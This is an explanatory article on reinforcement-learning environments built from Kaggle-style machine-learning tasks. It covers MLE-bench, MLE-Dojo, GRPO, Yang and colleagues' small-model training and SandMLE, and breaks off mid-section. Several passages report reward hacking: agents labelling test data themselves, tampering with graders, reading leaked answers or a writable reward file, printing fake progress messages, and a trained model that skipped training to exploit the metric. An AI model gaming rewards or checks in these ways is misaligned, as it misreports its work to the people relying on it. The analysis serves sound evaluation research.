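# Reinforcement-learning environments built from machine-learning engineering and research tasks

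## What a reinforcement-learning environment for machine-learning work consists of

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusting the model so that whatever led to high rewards becomes more likely. In recent years it has made language models very strong at mathematics and programming, two fields in which a computer can check the work. It can run a program's tests, or it can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, as in the setup that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.

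Several groups now apply reinforcement learning to machine-learning work. They give a language model a dataset, a published paper or a working training script, let it write code and run experiments, and reward it for the result. Whether a model can learn to do AI research this way depends largely on how many of the important results in research a computer can check, and on what tasks built around those results leave out.

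An environment consists of a machine-learning engineering or research task, the tools and data to work on it, and a grader that turns the outcome into a number, called the reward.

### One task from start to finish

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. An organiser posts a dataset and a metric, teams send in predictions, and a leaderboard ranks the teams. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past competitions into tasks for AI agents, such as building a program that detects insults in online comments. Each task contains the description from the competition's web page, the data, grading code and a snapshot of the human leaderboard.

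Kaggle often doesn't release the test answers, even after a competition ends. In those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth, and checked that a sample submission scored about the same on the old and new sets. The new test set is hidden, meaning that the agent gets the inputs but never the answers. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a training effort by Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, uses a typical layout: a public folder with the description, training data and test inputs, a private folder with the answers, and a short script that compares a submission with the answers.

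The agent begins by reading the description. Its language model is the policy, the rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An action is usually a piece of code. A scaffold, which some papers call a "harness", is an ordinary program that gives the model tools and memory and prompts it for another try. The environment runs the code and returns the terminal output, which may include printed text, an error message, or a score on training comments that the agent set aside for checking. For example, the first program might crash while loading the file, the second might train a simple classifier on word counts, and the third might replace that classifier with a small fine-tuned language model. A complete attempt, called a rollout, ends when the agent submits a file with one prediction per test comment or runs out of time.

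The grader then runs. The metric in the insult task is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insult gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. According to the figures in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the leaderboard has fifty human teams, and a gold medal requires 0.83321. If the agent's file scores 0.84, that number, or something computed from it, is the reward. If the purpose is to test the model, the process ends here. In training, the model is updated only then.

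### How a score changes the model

A score of 0.84 is hard to use on its own. It would win gold for spotting insults, while another competition in the same collection, on predicting which requests for free pizza succeed, demands 0.979. Training methods therefore work with the advantage: how much better a rollout did than some comparison. PPO, an older method, trains a second neural network to predict what reward to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped it. Its method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For rollout i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

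Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.

For example, four rollouts of the insult task might each earn a reward based on where they would have placed among the 50 human teams. The first places fifth (reward 0.90), the second 20th (0.60) and the third 25th (0.50), while the fourth crashes and submits nothing (0). The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation about 0.32, so the advantages are +1.23, +0.31, 0 and −1.54. The update makes the text that the model wrote in the fifth-placed rollout more likely, does the same more weakly for the 20th-placed one, has no effect on the text from the 25th-placed one, and makes the text that led to the crash less likely. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes small. The calculation covers only the text the model wrote, not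 the terminal output in between, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*.

All the text in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if the best rollout spent an hour on a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. Only a large number of rollouts can average that out. If all four rollouts crash, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so a task far beyond the model's ability is useless for training it.

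*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also produces large advantages when the rewards in a group are close together, because the deviation is then small. If three rollouts score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the last gets an advantage of +1.73, more than the gold-medal rollout received above. In machine learning, a difference of 0.01 may come only from a training run's random seed, whereas the difference between 0 and 1 in mathematics is usually real.

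The choice of reward matters just as much. If the reward is 1 for any medal and 0 otherwise, the same four rollouts get +1, +1, −1 and −1, because 20th place out of 50 is just enough for bronze. Gold and bronze then count the same, as do a decent program that narrowly missed a medal and a program that crashed.

### Medals and ranks

Medals are still the usual way to report results. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, left out the less carefully vetted community ones, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. They rated 22 of these low-complexity, meaning an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. Another 38 are medium (two to ten hours) and 15 are high. The 22 low-complexity competitions make up MLE-bench Lite, which most papers report because the full set is expensive to run.

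The medal thresholds follow Kaggle's rules and depend on the number of teams. With fewer than 100 teams, the top 40% get at least bronze and the top 10% get gold. With 1,000 or more, the top 10% get at least bronze, and gold goes to the first ten plus one more for every 500 teams. The medal rate is the share of attempts that would have won a medal of any colour. In 2024 the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview model in a scaffold called AIDE, reached 16.9% with 24 hours per competition. In November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48.

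The medal rate is a coarse measure, though. On 22 tasks, each medal adds 4.5 percentage points, so a nine-point improvement in a single run means medals in two more competitions. Repeating the runs averages out some of the luck, but the result is still based on the same 22 tasks. The rate also depends on how medals are counted. The rate for o1-preview doubled to 34.1% when it had eight tries per competition and a medal in any of them counted. *ScienceFlow* (2026), another agent for this kind of work, won a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72.0%; its average rate over the runs is 70.2%.

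Some medals are also easy to win. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) lists a score of 0.870 on the insult task for a three-billion-parameter model with no extra training, which is well above the gold threshold. Agents have newer tools than the people who set those thresholds. In *MLE-World* (2026), one of the 17 tasks, which had a small leaderboard, produced more than half of all the golds, while nine tasks never produced a medal. One method there beat another by 9.8 points in gold medals but trailed it by 4.4 points in the average share of human entries beaten. That average share seems the safer measure for comparing two versions of a model.

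*MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of this sort called HumanRank, defined as s = 1 − p/N, where p is the agent's position on the human leaderboard and N is the number of entries. Fifth place out of 50 gives 0.90, as in the example above. Kaggle keeps a public leaderboard during the competition and a private one for the final ranking, and the reward is the average of the two values. Qiang and colleagues chose HumanRank because it puts every metric on the same scale from 0 to 1 and rewards progress well short of a medal. An improvement too small to overtake anyone doesn't raise the reward, so the link between score and rank is not quite strict, as they call it. The value also depends on which teams entered, and 0.90 in a field of 50 is not the same achievement as 0.90 in a field of 3,000.

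MLE-Dojo is a set of more than 200 Kaggle competitions with an interactive interface, 150 of them for training and 50 for evaluation. An agent can take five actions: request information about the task, test a piece of code, run code as a full submission, look up its history, or reset everything. In the 2025 tests, each agent had 15 steps, and the best of eight models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a HumanRank of 62% on the Lite competitions and around 40% on the others.

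MLE-Dojo returns the actual score for every full submission, with no separate limit on how many an agent makes, whereas the checking tool in MLE-bench checks only whether a file has a valid format. This feedback helps an agent learn, but it makes the score a less reliable measure, because the agent can keep whatever happened to suit the test set. Chen and colleagues, following the official MLE-bench leaderboard, leave entries that used such feedback out of their comparison.

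### Measuring, training and searching

A benchmark is used to measure a model, and a training environment to change it. The same competition can serve either purpose, so developers have to keep the training and evaluation sets separate. MLE-Dojo contains 68 of the 75 MLE-bench competitions, so *AceGRPO* (2026), which used MLE-Dojo for training, first removed those 68, leaving 134.

A subtler leak, and one that is harder to prevent, is that a model's training data may already include the winning solutions from the internet. Chan and colleagues tested for this by rewriting all 75 descriptions to make the competitions unrecognisable. The medal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals, which suggests that it gained little from recognising the competitions. They do not claim that this will hold for later models, and they note that the base model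 of GPT-4 could reproduce rows from one well-known Kaggle dataset.

An agent can also get better results without training, by searching through candidate programs. AIDE, for instance, keeps a tree of these programs and repeatedly asks the model to repair or improve the promising ones. In the first MLE-bench tests, GPT-4o with the same weights won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, and in 0.8% and 4.4% with two general-purpose scaffolds. Chen and colleagues also achieved their 76.0% without training, by building a better scaffold around ready-made Gemini models.

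Search does not change the model, however long it runs, and Yang and colleagues saw only slightly better solutions after running a strong scaffold for days on one task. A memory that persists between runs somewhat blurs the distinction between search and training. The system in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) won medals in 40.9% of the Lite competitions when it started without stored skills and in 77.3% after it had built up a store of them. A high medal rate is therefore not evidence that training worked. Showing that requires running the model before and after training in the same scaffold, as *Frontis-MA1* does. Many leaderboard entries lack this comparison.

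### Where the reward comes from

Environments for machine-learning work fall into three families, distinguished by the source of the reward. In competitions, the reward is the score on hidden data, either raw or converted into a rank or a medal.

In paper replication, the agent receives a published paper and has to rebuild its experiments. Success can't be measured with a single number, so the designers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as whether the code implements the paper's loss function or whether the trained model comes close to the reported accuracy. A judge model, another language model, grades the work against the rubric. This allows partial credit and makes it possible to grade work that has no natural metric. However, the judge can make mistakes or score work too highly because the write-up is convincing.

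A research gym offers open problems with starting code, and the reward is the measured result of an experiment. Qiang and colleagues consider MLGym, which has 13 tasks, the system most similar to their own. In a typical problem, from *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), an agent must quickly train a small language model until its error falls below a target. One successful edit rewrote part of the optimizer, the component that adjusts a network's weights, to run faster on the graphics chip. Research gyms don't scale the reward against a human leaderboard, and nobody knows the best possible answer to their problems, so in principle an agent can earn reward for something new.

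Even in a research gym, a person has chosen the problem and the metric to improve. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own benchmark. Kaggle competitions supply clean data and a clear metric, whereas in real AI research, they write, "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the problem". Competitions can't train that skill directly, and whether models learn it anyway is an empirical question. The answer matters commercially because frontier laboratories now buy training environments from outside suppliers.

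### When the reward and the task come apart

In the insult task, a capable language model could read the test comments, judge each one itself and write down the answers. It might achieve an excellent AUC without doing any machine-learning engineering. MLE-bench forbids this by requiring a separate model to produce the predictions, and it provides a tool that searches the agent's logs for violations.

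This is an instance of reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines the term as a policy in training earning high reward without completing the intended task. The update uses only the reward, so training reinforces the trick just as it would an honest solution. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines reward hacking more broadly as shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements while violating its purpose, which also covers a finished model under test.

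Atinafu and Cohen (2026) argue in *RewardHackingAgents* that machine-learning tasks are especially vulnerable to reward hacking because a single number determines success and the agent often works close to the code that produces it. The agent can tamper with the evaluation or access the held-out answers during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports dozens of training environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model, mostly by accident, through feedback text, error messages or stray metadata. In one variant, the test program read the reward from a file that the agent could write to.

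### Why every step costs so much

Checking a mathematics answer takes almost no time, and software tests run in seconds, but grading a machine-learning program requires running it, which usually means training a model. Zhou and colleagues express the total execution time for one training example as the number of rollouts in the group, multiplied by the number of steps in each rollout and the time one execution takes.

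A group of eight rollouts on one task, as in *AceGRPO*, needs up to 120 executions if each rollout has 15 steps, as in the MLE-Dojo tests. Zhou and colleagues report an average of nearly 200 seconds per execution for standard tasks, so 120 executions would take more than six hours of machine time. If each execution were a three-second software test, they would take six minutes. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to every question. Sixty-four attempts at one Kaggle competition, each using the full 24 hours that MLE-bench allows, would take 1,536 GPU-hours, which is close to the 1,800 that Chan and colleagues need to attempt all 75 competitions once. Running the attempts in parallel would shorten the wait but use the same number of GPU-hours.

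Anyone who trains on such tasks therefore has to limit the size of the model, the number of tasks, the amount of data or the running time. Some have the model imitate recorded solutions instead of attempting the tasks itself. These choices affect what an agent can learn. If every program has to finish within a few minutes, no rollout can earn a reward for a method that needs a day to train.

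## A small model trained on twelve Kaggle competitions

A program's running time affects what a model learns as well as the cost of training, because a training system collects more results from fast programs than from slow ones. Yang and colleagues met this problem when training Alibaba's three-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 12 competitions from MLE-bench. They released the work in September 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. They call it the first to show what reinforcement learning can achieve in machine-learning engineering, even with a small model, but Liu, Chai and colleagues had already trained an agent on live machine-learning experiments in *ML-Agent* (2025), released four months before their work.

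In each attempt, the model sees a short description of the competition, a sample of the data and a list of installed packages. It writes a plan of three to five sentences and one complete program, all within 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Half of the prompts ask for a solution from scratch. The other half include an earlier program and its output, and ask for a better version. Yang and colleagues also tried giving crashed programs back to the model, but a model this small could rarely repair them.

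They used PPO, the method with a second network that predicts the reward, and trained until the reward stopped rising, which took one to three days on eight A100 GPUs. They started again from the original model each time, so the study produced 12 models, one per competition.

### Why training favours fast programs

To keep the hardware busy, the training system starts more programs than it needs and updates the model as soon as 128 of them have finished. Slow programs often miss the cut or time out. Yang and colleagues approximate the effect with a formula. If the model writes program x with probability π(x), and x takes Δt(x) seconds to run, then a period of T seconds yields about

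n(x) ≈ π(x) · T / Δt(x)

results from x. Suppose the model is equally likely to write a program that takes one second and a program that takes 100. In 1,000 seconds the system collects about 500 results from the first and five from the second. If both have the same advantage, the fast program has 100 times as much influence on the model. Even if the slow one had ten times the advantage, the fast one would still outweigh it.

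Yang and colleagues correct for this with a duration-aware update, which multiplies each result's contribution by the program's running time. The fast program then gets a total weight of 500 × 1 and the slow one 5 × 100, so their expected influence is equal. They prove that, under their formula, this update moves the model in the right direction on average. In practice they also divide each running time by the batch average, so that one very slow program can't cause an enormous update.

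The slow program's advantage is still estimated from only five results. If scores vary equally for both programs, an average over five is ten times as uncertain as an average over 500, and the weighting gives a single lucky result 100 times its normal effect. The weighting also doesn't help programs that never finish.

The formula is also an idealisation because it assumes that the machines divide their time between the two programs in proportion to the probabilities. A machine that ran every program to the end before starting the next would return as many slow results as fast ones, though at a low rate. The bias therefore comes from the cut-offs, and multiplying by running time corrects it only roughly.

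The effect was clear in the competition to predict which requests for free pizza succeed. Without the correction, the average running time fell sharply during training, and the model settled on logistic regression, a simple classifier that finished in under a second and scored 0.64. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.65 but took longer. With the correction, the model also found slower methods, including one program that ran for 115 seconds and scored 0.66.

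Duration-aware updates raised the best scores by an average of 3.85% across all the tasks. Running times still fell during training, which Yang and colleagues attribute to good programs generally being fast. That may be true of these 12 competitions, where a two-minute program counts as slow, but it is less likely for tasks where a good solution has to train for hours.

### Partial credit for programs that crash

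A model of this size often writes code that fails before it trains anything, for example by importing a package that doesn't exist or reading a file in the wrong format. If every failure earns the same reward, a program that crashes on its first line scores as well as one that makes all its predictions and then saves them in the wrong folder.

Yang and colleagues therefore give partial credit. A complete failure earns −10, and each of seven signs of progress adds 0.1. The signs include importing the packages, loading the data, defining a model, training it and predicting the test labels. A program that shows all seven but never produces a valid submission earns −9.3. A valid submission earns its actual score, with the sign flipped if lower scores are better.

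A second copy of Qwen2.5-3B, which stays unchanged during training, edits each program before it runs so that the environment can detect the stages. For example, it inserts a statement that prints "loaded data" after the line that loads the data. The environment then searches the terminal output for these phrases. If the model in training wrote the statements itself, it could earn credit by printing "loaded data" without loading anything, and training would make such false reports more common.

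Even with the second copy frozen, the model in training could presumably write a program that prints the same phrases, because the search covers only the output. Yang and colleagues accept that some hacking remains possible and rely on the relative sizes of the rewards to discourage it. All seven phrases together are worth 0.7 points, while a valid submission is usually worth about ten points more than a crash.

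That scale doesn't suit every metric. In one competition, entrants predict the probability that a person will prefer one chatbot's answer to another's. The metric, log loss, has no upper limit, and the untrained model scored 11.48. The reward would be −11.48, which is worse than the reward for submitting nothing.

Partial credit raised the best scores by 22.06% on average, far more than the duration-aware updates did. Without it, more training runs failed to produce a valid submission, including one on a competition about diseased plant leaves. Much of what the small model learned was therefore how to write a program that runs to the end.

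### The tweet competition

In another competition, each row contains a tweet and a sentiment label, and the task is to extract the words that express the sentiment. The metric is the Jaccard score, which is the number of words shared by the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the number of distinct words across both. If the correct answer is "so happy" and the program returns "happy today", the score is 1/3.

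In one training run, the model stopped using machine learning on this task. The program that Yang and colleagues print never opens the training data. It defines the Jaccard score as a function, splits each test tweet into words, and picks the word that scores highest against the whole tweet. Every word in a tweet gets the same score, so the program as printed returns the first one.

Crude rules can score fairly well in this competition. *Subsentence Extraction from Text Using Coverage-Based Deep Learning Language Models* (2021) shows that the correct phrase for a neutral tweet in this dataset is the whole tweet, so a program that copies the text gets those rows right without learning anything.

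There is a reasonable case that this isn't reward hacking. The program doesn't touch the hidden answers or tamper with the grader, and a fixed rule is a normal first attempt in a Kaggle competition. If a rule beat every trained model, an engineer would be right to use it. The program may break the MLE-bench rule about using a separate model, but Chan and colleagues explain that rule mainly as a way to stop agents from recalling memorised labels, which word matching doesn't do.

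But the prompt told the model to solve the task "by training a model", and the model didn't train one. Yang and colleagues describe the result as exploiting the evaluation metric. They also present it as a poor solution in which training got stuck. The model earned reward without doing the intended task, so this seems to qualify as a mild case.

In the preprint, Yang and colleagues trace the problem to the difficulty of loading the training data. A program that skips the data has fewer chances to crash, so early in training it may be one of the few that earn a real score. Partial credit helps because more ambitious programs no longer score as total failures. But it does not penalise skipping the data, because a valid submission gets its test score whether or not the program trained a model.

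The final score in this competition was 0.596. For comparison, the Kaggle participant banagg reports in *Kaggle TSE* that a two-person entry built on DistilBERT, a small language model, scored 0.706 on the original private leaderboard. Yang and colleagues print finished programs only from the pizza competition and one on grading essays, so it is unclear whether the program that scored 0.596 learned anything from the training tweets.

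### The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Yang and colleagues compared their specialists with larger models that ran in the AIDE scaffold without further training. They took most of the larger models' scores from the original MLE-bench runs. All scores in the table are averages over three runs.

| Competition | Untrained Qwen2.5-3B with AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE | GPT-4o with AIDE, 100 hours | Trained Qwen2.5-3B |
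|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza requests (higher is better) | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| Tweet phrases (higher is better) | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.283 | 0.596 |
| Leaf species (lower is better) | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.846 | 0.124 |
| Patent phrases (higher is better) | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.588 | 0.527 |

The paper reports that the trained model did best on 8 of the 12 tasks and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22%. In the paper's own table, however, the model ranks first on only 7 tasks, and it beats Claude on 8 of the 11 where Claude has a score.

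The models in this comparison are now outdated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE won medals in only 7.6% of the MLE-bench competitions in 2024, and *Frontis-MA1* uses GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison. The trained model's score of 0.663 on the pizza requests is also far below the gold threshold.

The 22% is an average of percentage changes on different metrics, and some of the largest changes reflect Claude's failures. In one tabular competition, Claude's three runs had an average accuracy of 0.645 with a standard error of 0.315, which is possible only if two runs scored about 0.96 and the third scored close to zero. The trained model scored 0.951, so it beat Claude's average but probably scored below two of Claude's three runs.

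In the chatbot competition, the trained model did only slightly better than guessing, and the larger models did worse than guessing. A program that always gave each of the three possible outcomes (the first answer wins, the second wins, or they tie) a probability of one third would have a log loss of 1.099. The trained model's log loss was 1.081, about half of Claude's 2.211.

The gains over the untrained model are more convincing. The trained model scored better on all 12 tasks. The untrained scores in the table come from a different scaffold, but Yang and colleagues also plot the best score during training. On many tasks, that score starts low and rises above Claude's. Training the model on its own best programs, a simpler method called STaR, had little effect on the pizza task.

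### Chosen tasks, chosen samples and a shared test set

Yang and colleagues picked the 12 competitions because the untrained Qwen model could produce at least one valid submission in 128 tries. Reinforcement learning needs those occasional successes, but they applied no such filter for Claude or GPT-4o, which biases the comparison towards Qwen. The results also provide little evidence about the other 63 competitions in MLE-bench.

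The trained model's score in each run is also the best of 128 programs. Yang and colleagues point out that AIDE tries many programs too, with averages between 277 and 681 on the four tasks they counted. That answers the objection about the number of attempts, but they selected the trained model's best program by its test score, while AIDE has no access to that score and has to rely on its own estimates. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's medal count sometimes fell during a run because AIDE had switched to a worse program.

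Selecting that way inflates scores. If 128 programs were equally good and their test scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best score would on average be about 0.026 too high. The trained model leads GPT-4o by 0.025 on the pizza task. With only eight samples, its best score there drops to 0.621, below Claude's 0.627. Going from 64 samples to 128 or 256 makes almost no difference.

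A more basic problem is that the reward and the reported score appear to come from the same test set. The preprint explicitly describes the reward as performance on the test split, while the conference version refers to "held-out data". In both versions, the MLE-bench grader supplies the reward during training and grades the final 128 programs, and neither version describes a second set of answers. At 128 programs per update, the grader would check 6,400 programs against the test answers over 50 updates.

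The model never sees the answers themselves, and a short program has little room to memorise them, so overfitting of this kind can't plausibly explain a rise from 0.065 to 0.527 on the patent task. It could explain a lead of 0.02 or 0.03.

The largest percentage gain over Claude was in the leaf competition, but it warrants particular caution. Chan and colleagues made the test set from a tenth of 990 labelled examples, so the score is based on about 99 leaves. The gain also depended on prompts to improve earlier programs. Without them, the trained model's log loss was 0.469, slightly worse than Claude's 0.436. Those prompts improved results on 10 of the 12 tasks, and the average improvement across all 12 was 8%.

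A cleaner experiment would use half of the test data for the reward and the other half for the final score, and would pick the final program without looking at the second half. Until someone runs it, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the 22% figure: reinforcement learning can turn a small model that usually fails at a given competition into one that reliably produces a decent entry.

### One model for each competition

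Since each model practises on a single competition, the training works much like a search for one good program, with the model's weights storing what has worked so far. Yang and colleagues present it as a way to use computing power on a given task, so the amount it uses matters. Training takes eight GPUs one to three days, or 192 to 576 GPU-hours per competition, while the original MLE-bench runs used one smaller GPU for 24 hours, plus calls to a much larger model. Yang and colleagues do not match the two compute budgets, but they note that GPT-4o gained little from running for 100 hours, so more time alone would probably not have closed the gap.

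A search of this kind can be worth running if the one program it produces is valuable enough. For an agent that does research, it matters whether practice on some tasks helps with others, and the study provides no evidence on that. Yang and colleagues report no test of the pizza-trained agent on any other competition, such as the leaf or tweet ones. They leave training one agent on many tasks, and testing it on new ones, to future work. Zhou and colleagues have since trained across many small synthetic competitions, and *Frontis-MA1* across 5,758 generated tasks.

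## SandMLE: synthetic competitions small enough for fast training

Training an agent on hundreds of competitions means waiting for a very large number of programs to finish. SandMLE, a system from Zhou and colleagues at Meta (April 2026), shortens the wait by generating artificial competitions with only 50 to 200 data samples each.

To compare running times, Zhou and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs for 60 competitions from MLE-bench and for the generated ones. The programs took an average of 196 seconds on the MLE-bench competitions and 14.3 seconds on the generated ones. SandMLE gives the model four rollouts per task and up to 20 steps in each, so 100 updates with 16 tasks each can require 128,000 executions. These runs would take about 7,000 hours of machine time on the real competitions and about 510 on the generated ones.

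The 60 real competitions contain 4.09 million samples on average, about 30,000 times as many as a typical generated one, but their programs took only about 14 times as long to run. Much of the 14 seconds that programs still take on the generated competitions is probably fixed overhead, such as loading software libraries, so shrinking the datasets further would save little time.

Some groups try to avoid running programs. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues have a language model predict which of two programs will score higher, and their agent reached good solutions six times faster. *MLE-World* predicts a program's whole terminal output and is correct for 77.9% of new programs, though only on competitions in its training data. Both use the predictions to guide a search. A predictor would be riskier as a training reward, because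 training would favour programs whose scores it overestimates. Bad predictions can also harm a search. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a selector that picked the better program in 56% of pairs lowered the final scores of all three agents tested. SandMLE avoids prediction errors because it runs every program.

### Four language-model roles and one damaged road

The 60 real competitions also serve as seeds for the artificial ones. They come from the harder and development parts of MLE-bench, so the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite remain unseen. Language models then fill four roles:

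- The Data Strategist reduces a seed to its structure, such as the type of data and the number of classes, and ignores the topic. It picks a new industry where such data could arise, adds difficulties such as blur or typing errors, and invents a hidden rule that connects the inputs to the labels.
- The MLE Developer writes a script that generates the training data, test data and answers, and computes the score thresholds for the medals.
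- The MLOps Engineer writes the grader.
- The Technical Writer writes the description that the agent will read.

One seed task is to identify the species of animals in wildlife photographs, with 23 classes, a few common and most rare. The Data Strategist turned it into a task about classifying road damage from cameras on moving vehicles. The script generates 147 artificial images of road surfaces with a standard method for random textures and adds cracks and potholes. The hidden rule sets the severity of the damage from the image's contrast and share of edges, and the type of damage from its texture. The images form short sequences in which motion blur gets worse from frame to frame, and the blur puts some lightly damaged roads in the "intact" class.

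The metric is macro-F1, which scores each class from 0 to 1 and averages the scores, so a rare type of damage counts as much as a common one. Gold requires 0.68 and silver 0.55. No human has entered this competition, and the thresholds come from the generating script. The Data Strategist's instructions suggest simple programs as reference points, such as linear regression for bronze and a random forest for silver. In SandMLE's training tasks, a medal therefore means beating a baseline program or a computed target.

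Such small test sets make the scores noisy. The MLE Developer's instructions call for a test set about a fifth the size of the training set, which would be about 25 of the 147 images. If the task kept all 23 classes, many would have only one test image, and one lucky guess could raise the score by more than four points.

### Checking the thresholds

Before a task enters training, a program checks that its thresholds are in the right order. If higher scores are better, it requires

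gold > silver > bronze > median, and gold > dummy

where "dummy" is the score of a sample submission with placeholder predictions. For metrics where lower is better, the signs flip. This removes tasks in which, for instance, the script has mixed up the direction of the metric.

The condition on the dummy submission is weak because it only requires the gold threshold to be better than the dummy's score. A task with thresholds of 0.68, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25 would pass even if the dummy submission scored 0.60, and an agent could then earn silver by submitting it unchanged. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

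Zhou and colleagues started with 1,200 task specifications. After failures in generating the data or the grader, 1,106 remained, and the threshold check removed another 194. Of the remaining 912 tasks, 848 went into training and 64 into validation. They also compared four existing models on 64 of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 92.9% of its pairwise comparisons and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini won 25.5%, so the tasks separate strong models from weak ones.

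### Milestone rewards

The reward is a sum of fixed payments for milestones. An agent gets up to 0.1 for writing its reasoning in the required format, 0.3 for a valid submission, 0.1 for passing the median threshold, 0.2 each for bronze and silver, and 0.1 for gold. An agent that keeps to the format throughout therefore earns:

| Result | Total reward |
|---|---|
| No valid submission | 0.1 |
| Valid, below the median | 0.4 |
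| Above the median | 0.5 |
| Bronze | 0.7 |
| Silver | 0.9 |
| Gold | 1.0 |

Producing a valid file adds the most reward of any single step. Going from silver to gold adds a third as much, and an improvement that doesn't cross a threshold adds nothing.

The steps help because GRPO's training signal comes only from reward differences within a group of rollouts. If one rollout crashes, two produce valid files below the median and one reaches bronze, the rewards are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If the reward counted only format and gold, all four rollouts would earn 0.1 and the group would provide no training signal.

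Zhou and colleagues tested that sparse reward, with 0.1 for format and 0.9 for gold, on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. On MLE-bench Lite, the models won 3, 4 and 3 medals, the same as without training. With milestone rewards, they won 5, 5 and 6. This fits the large effect that Yang and colleagues saw from partial credit. But a reward for gold alone is a weak comparison. Comparing the milestone rewards with a reward for any medal, or for the share of baselines beaten, would have been a harder test of whether these particular milestones matter.

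### Results in medals

The main tests used ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and running code. The supervised baseline was trained to imitate solutions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the 60 seed competitions. The table shows medals won on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, then reinforcement learning |
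|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues report improvements of 20.3% to 66.9% over the supervised baseline, which amount to one or two more medals. They report no repeat runs, and luck alone can produce differences of that size. In *AceGRPO*, the medal rate of a closely related untrained 30B model varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, or 1.4 medals. Luck is a less likely explanation because all three models improved, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

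Reliability improved more clearly in the largest model, whose valid submissions rose from 15 to 22. The 8B model's fell from 15 to 14, so its extra medals came from better entries. With supervised training first, the 8B model reached 20 valid submissions.

The supervised baseline is also weaker than it could be, because it had 60 demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning had 848 tasks to practise on. According to the paper's text, imitation left the 30B model's medal rate unchanged, but the paper's table shows a rise from three medals to five. Imitation can achieve much more with more data. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 636 long recorded runs, and its medal rate on the same benchmark rose from 47.0% to 62.1% before any reinforcement learning.

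The absolute numbers also warrant some caution. Under the ReAct instructions, the agent can use a tool to grade its submission and must keep refining until the score is satisfactory. The example in those instructions names a competition from MLE-bench Lite, which suggests the agents could see their test scores during evaluation as well. The untrained models presumably had the same tool, so the comparison before and after training still holds.

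### Other scaffolds and other competitions

A model might learn habits that work only in the scaffold it trained in, so Zhou and colleagues tested the two larger models in AIDE and in AIRA, another scaffold that searches through candidate programs. In AIRA, training raised the 14B model's medal count from two to five and the 30B model's from four to six. In AIDE, the 14B model rose from six medals to seven, but the 30B model stayed at three. The 30B model's gold count there fell from two to one, and it beat the human median on four competitions both before and after training. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless say that SandMLE beats the untrained model in every combination of scaffold and benchmark.

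On 62 further competitions from MLE-Dojo, the 30B model's HumanRank rose from 29.1 to 38.6 in MLE-Dojo's own scaffold and from 26.0 to 28.7 in AIDE. The 14B model gained three points in the MLE-Dojo scaffold but almost nothing in AIDE (37.7 to 37.9). In the MLE-Dojo scaffold, the supervised 30B model made valid submissions on only 17.7% of the competitions, compared with 71.0% for the untrained model and 83.9% after reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that practice in an environment can produce more robust behavior than copying a small set of solutions.

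Most of the gains on MLE-Dojo seem to come from submitting more valid files. Assuming invalid files score zero, the average HumanRank of valid files rose only for the 30B model in MLE-Dojo's scaffold, from about 41 to 46. It fell for the other three combinations of model and scaffold, though the newly valid files may come from harder competitions, which would lower the average.

### AceGRPO keeps the real competitions

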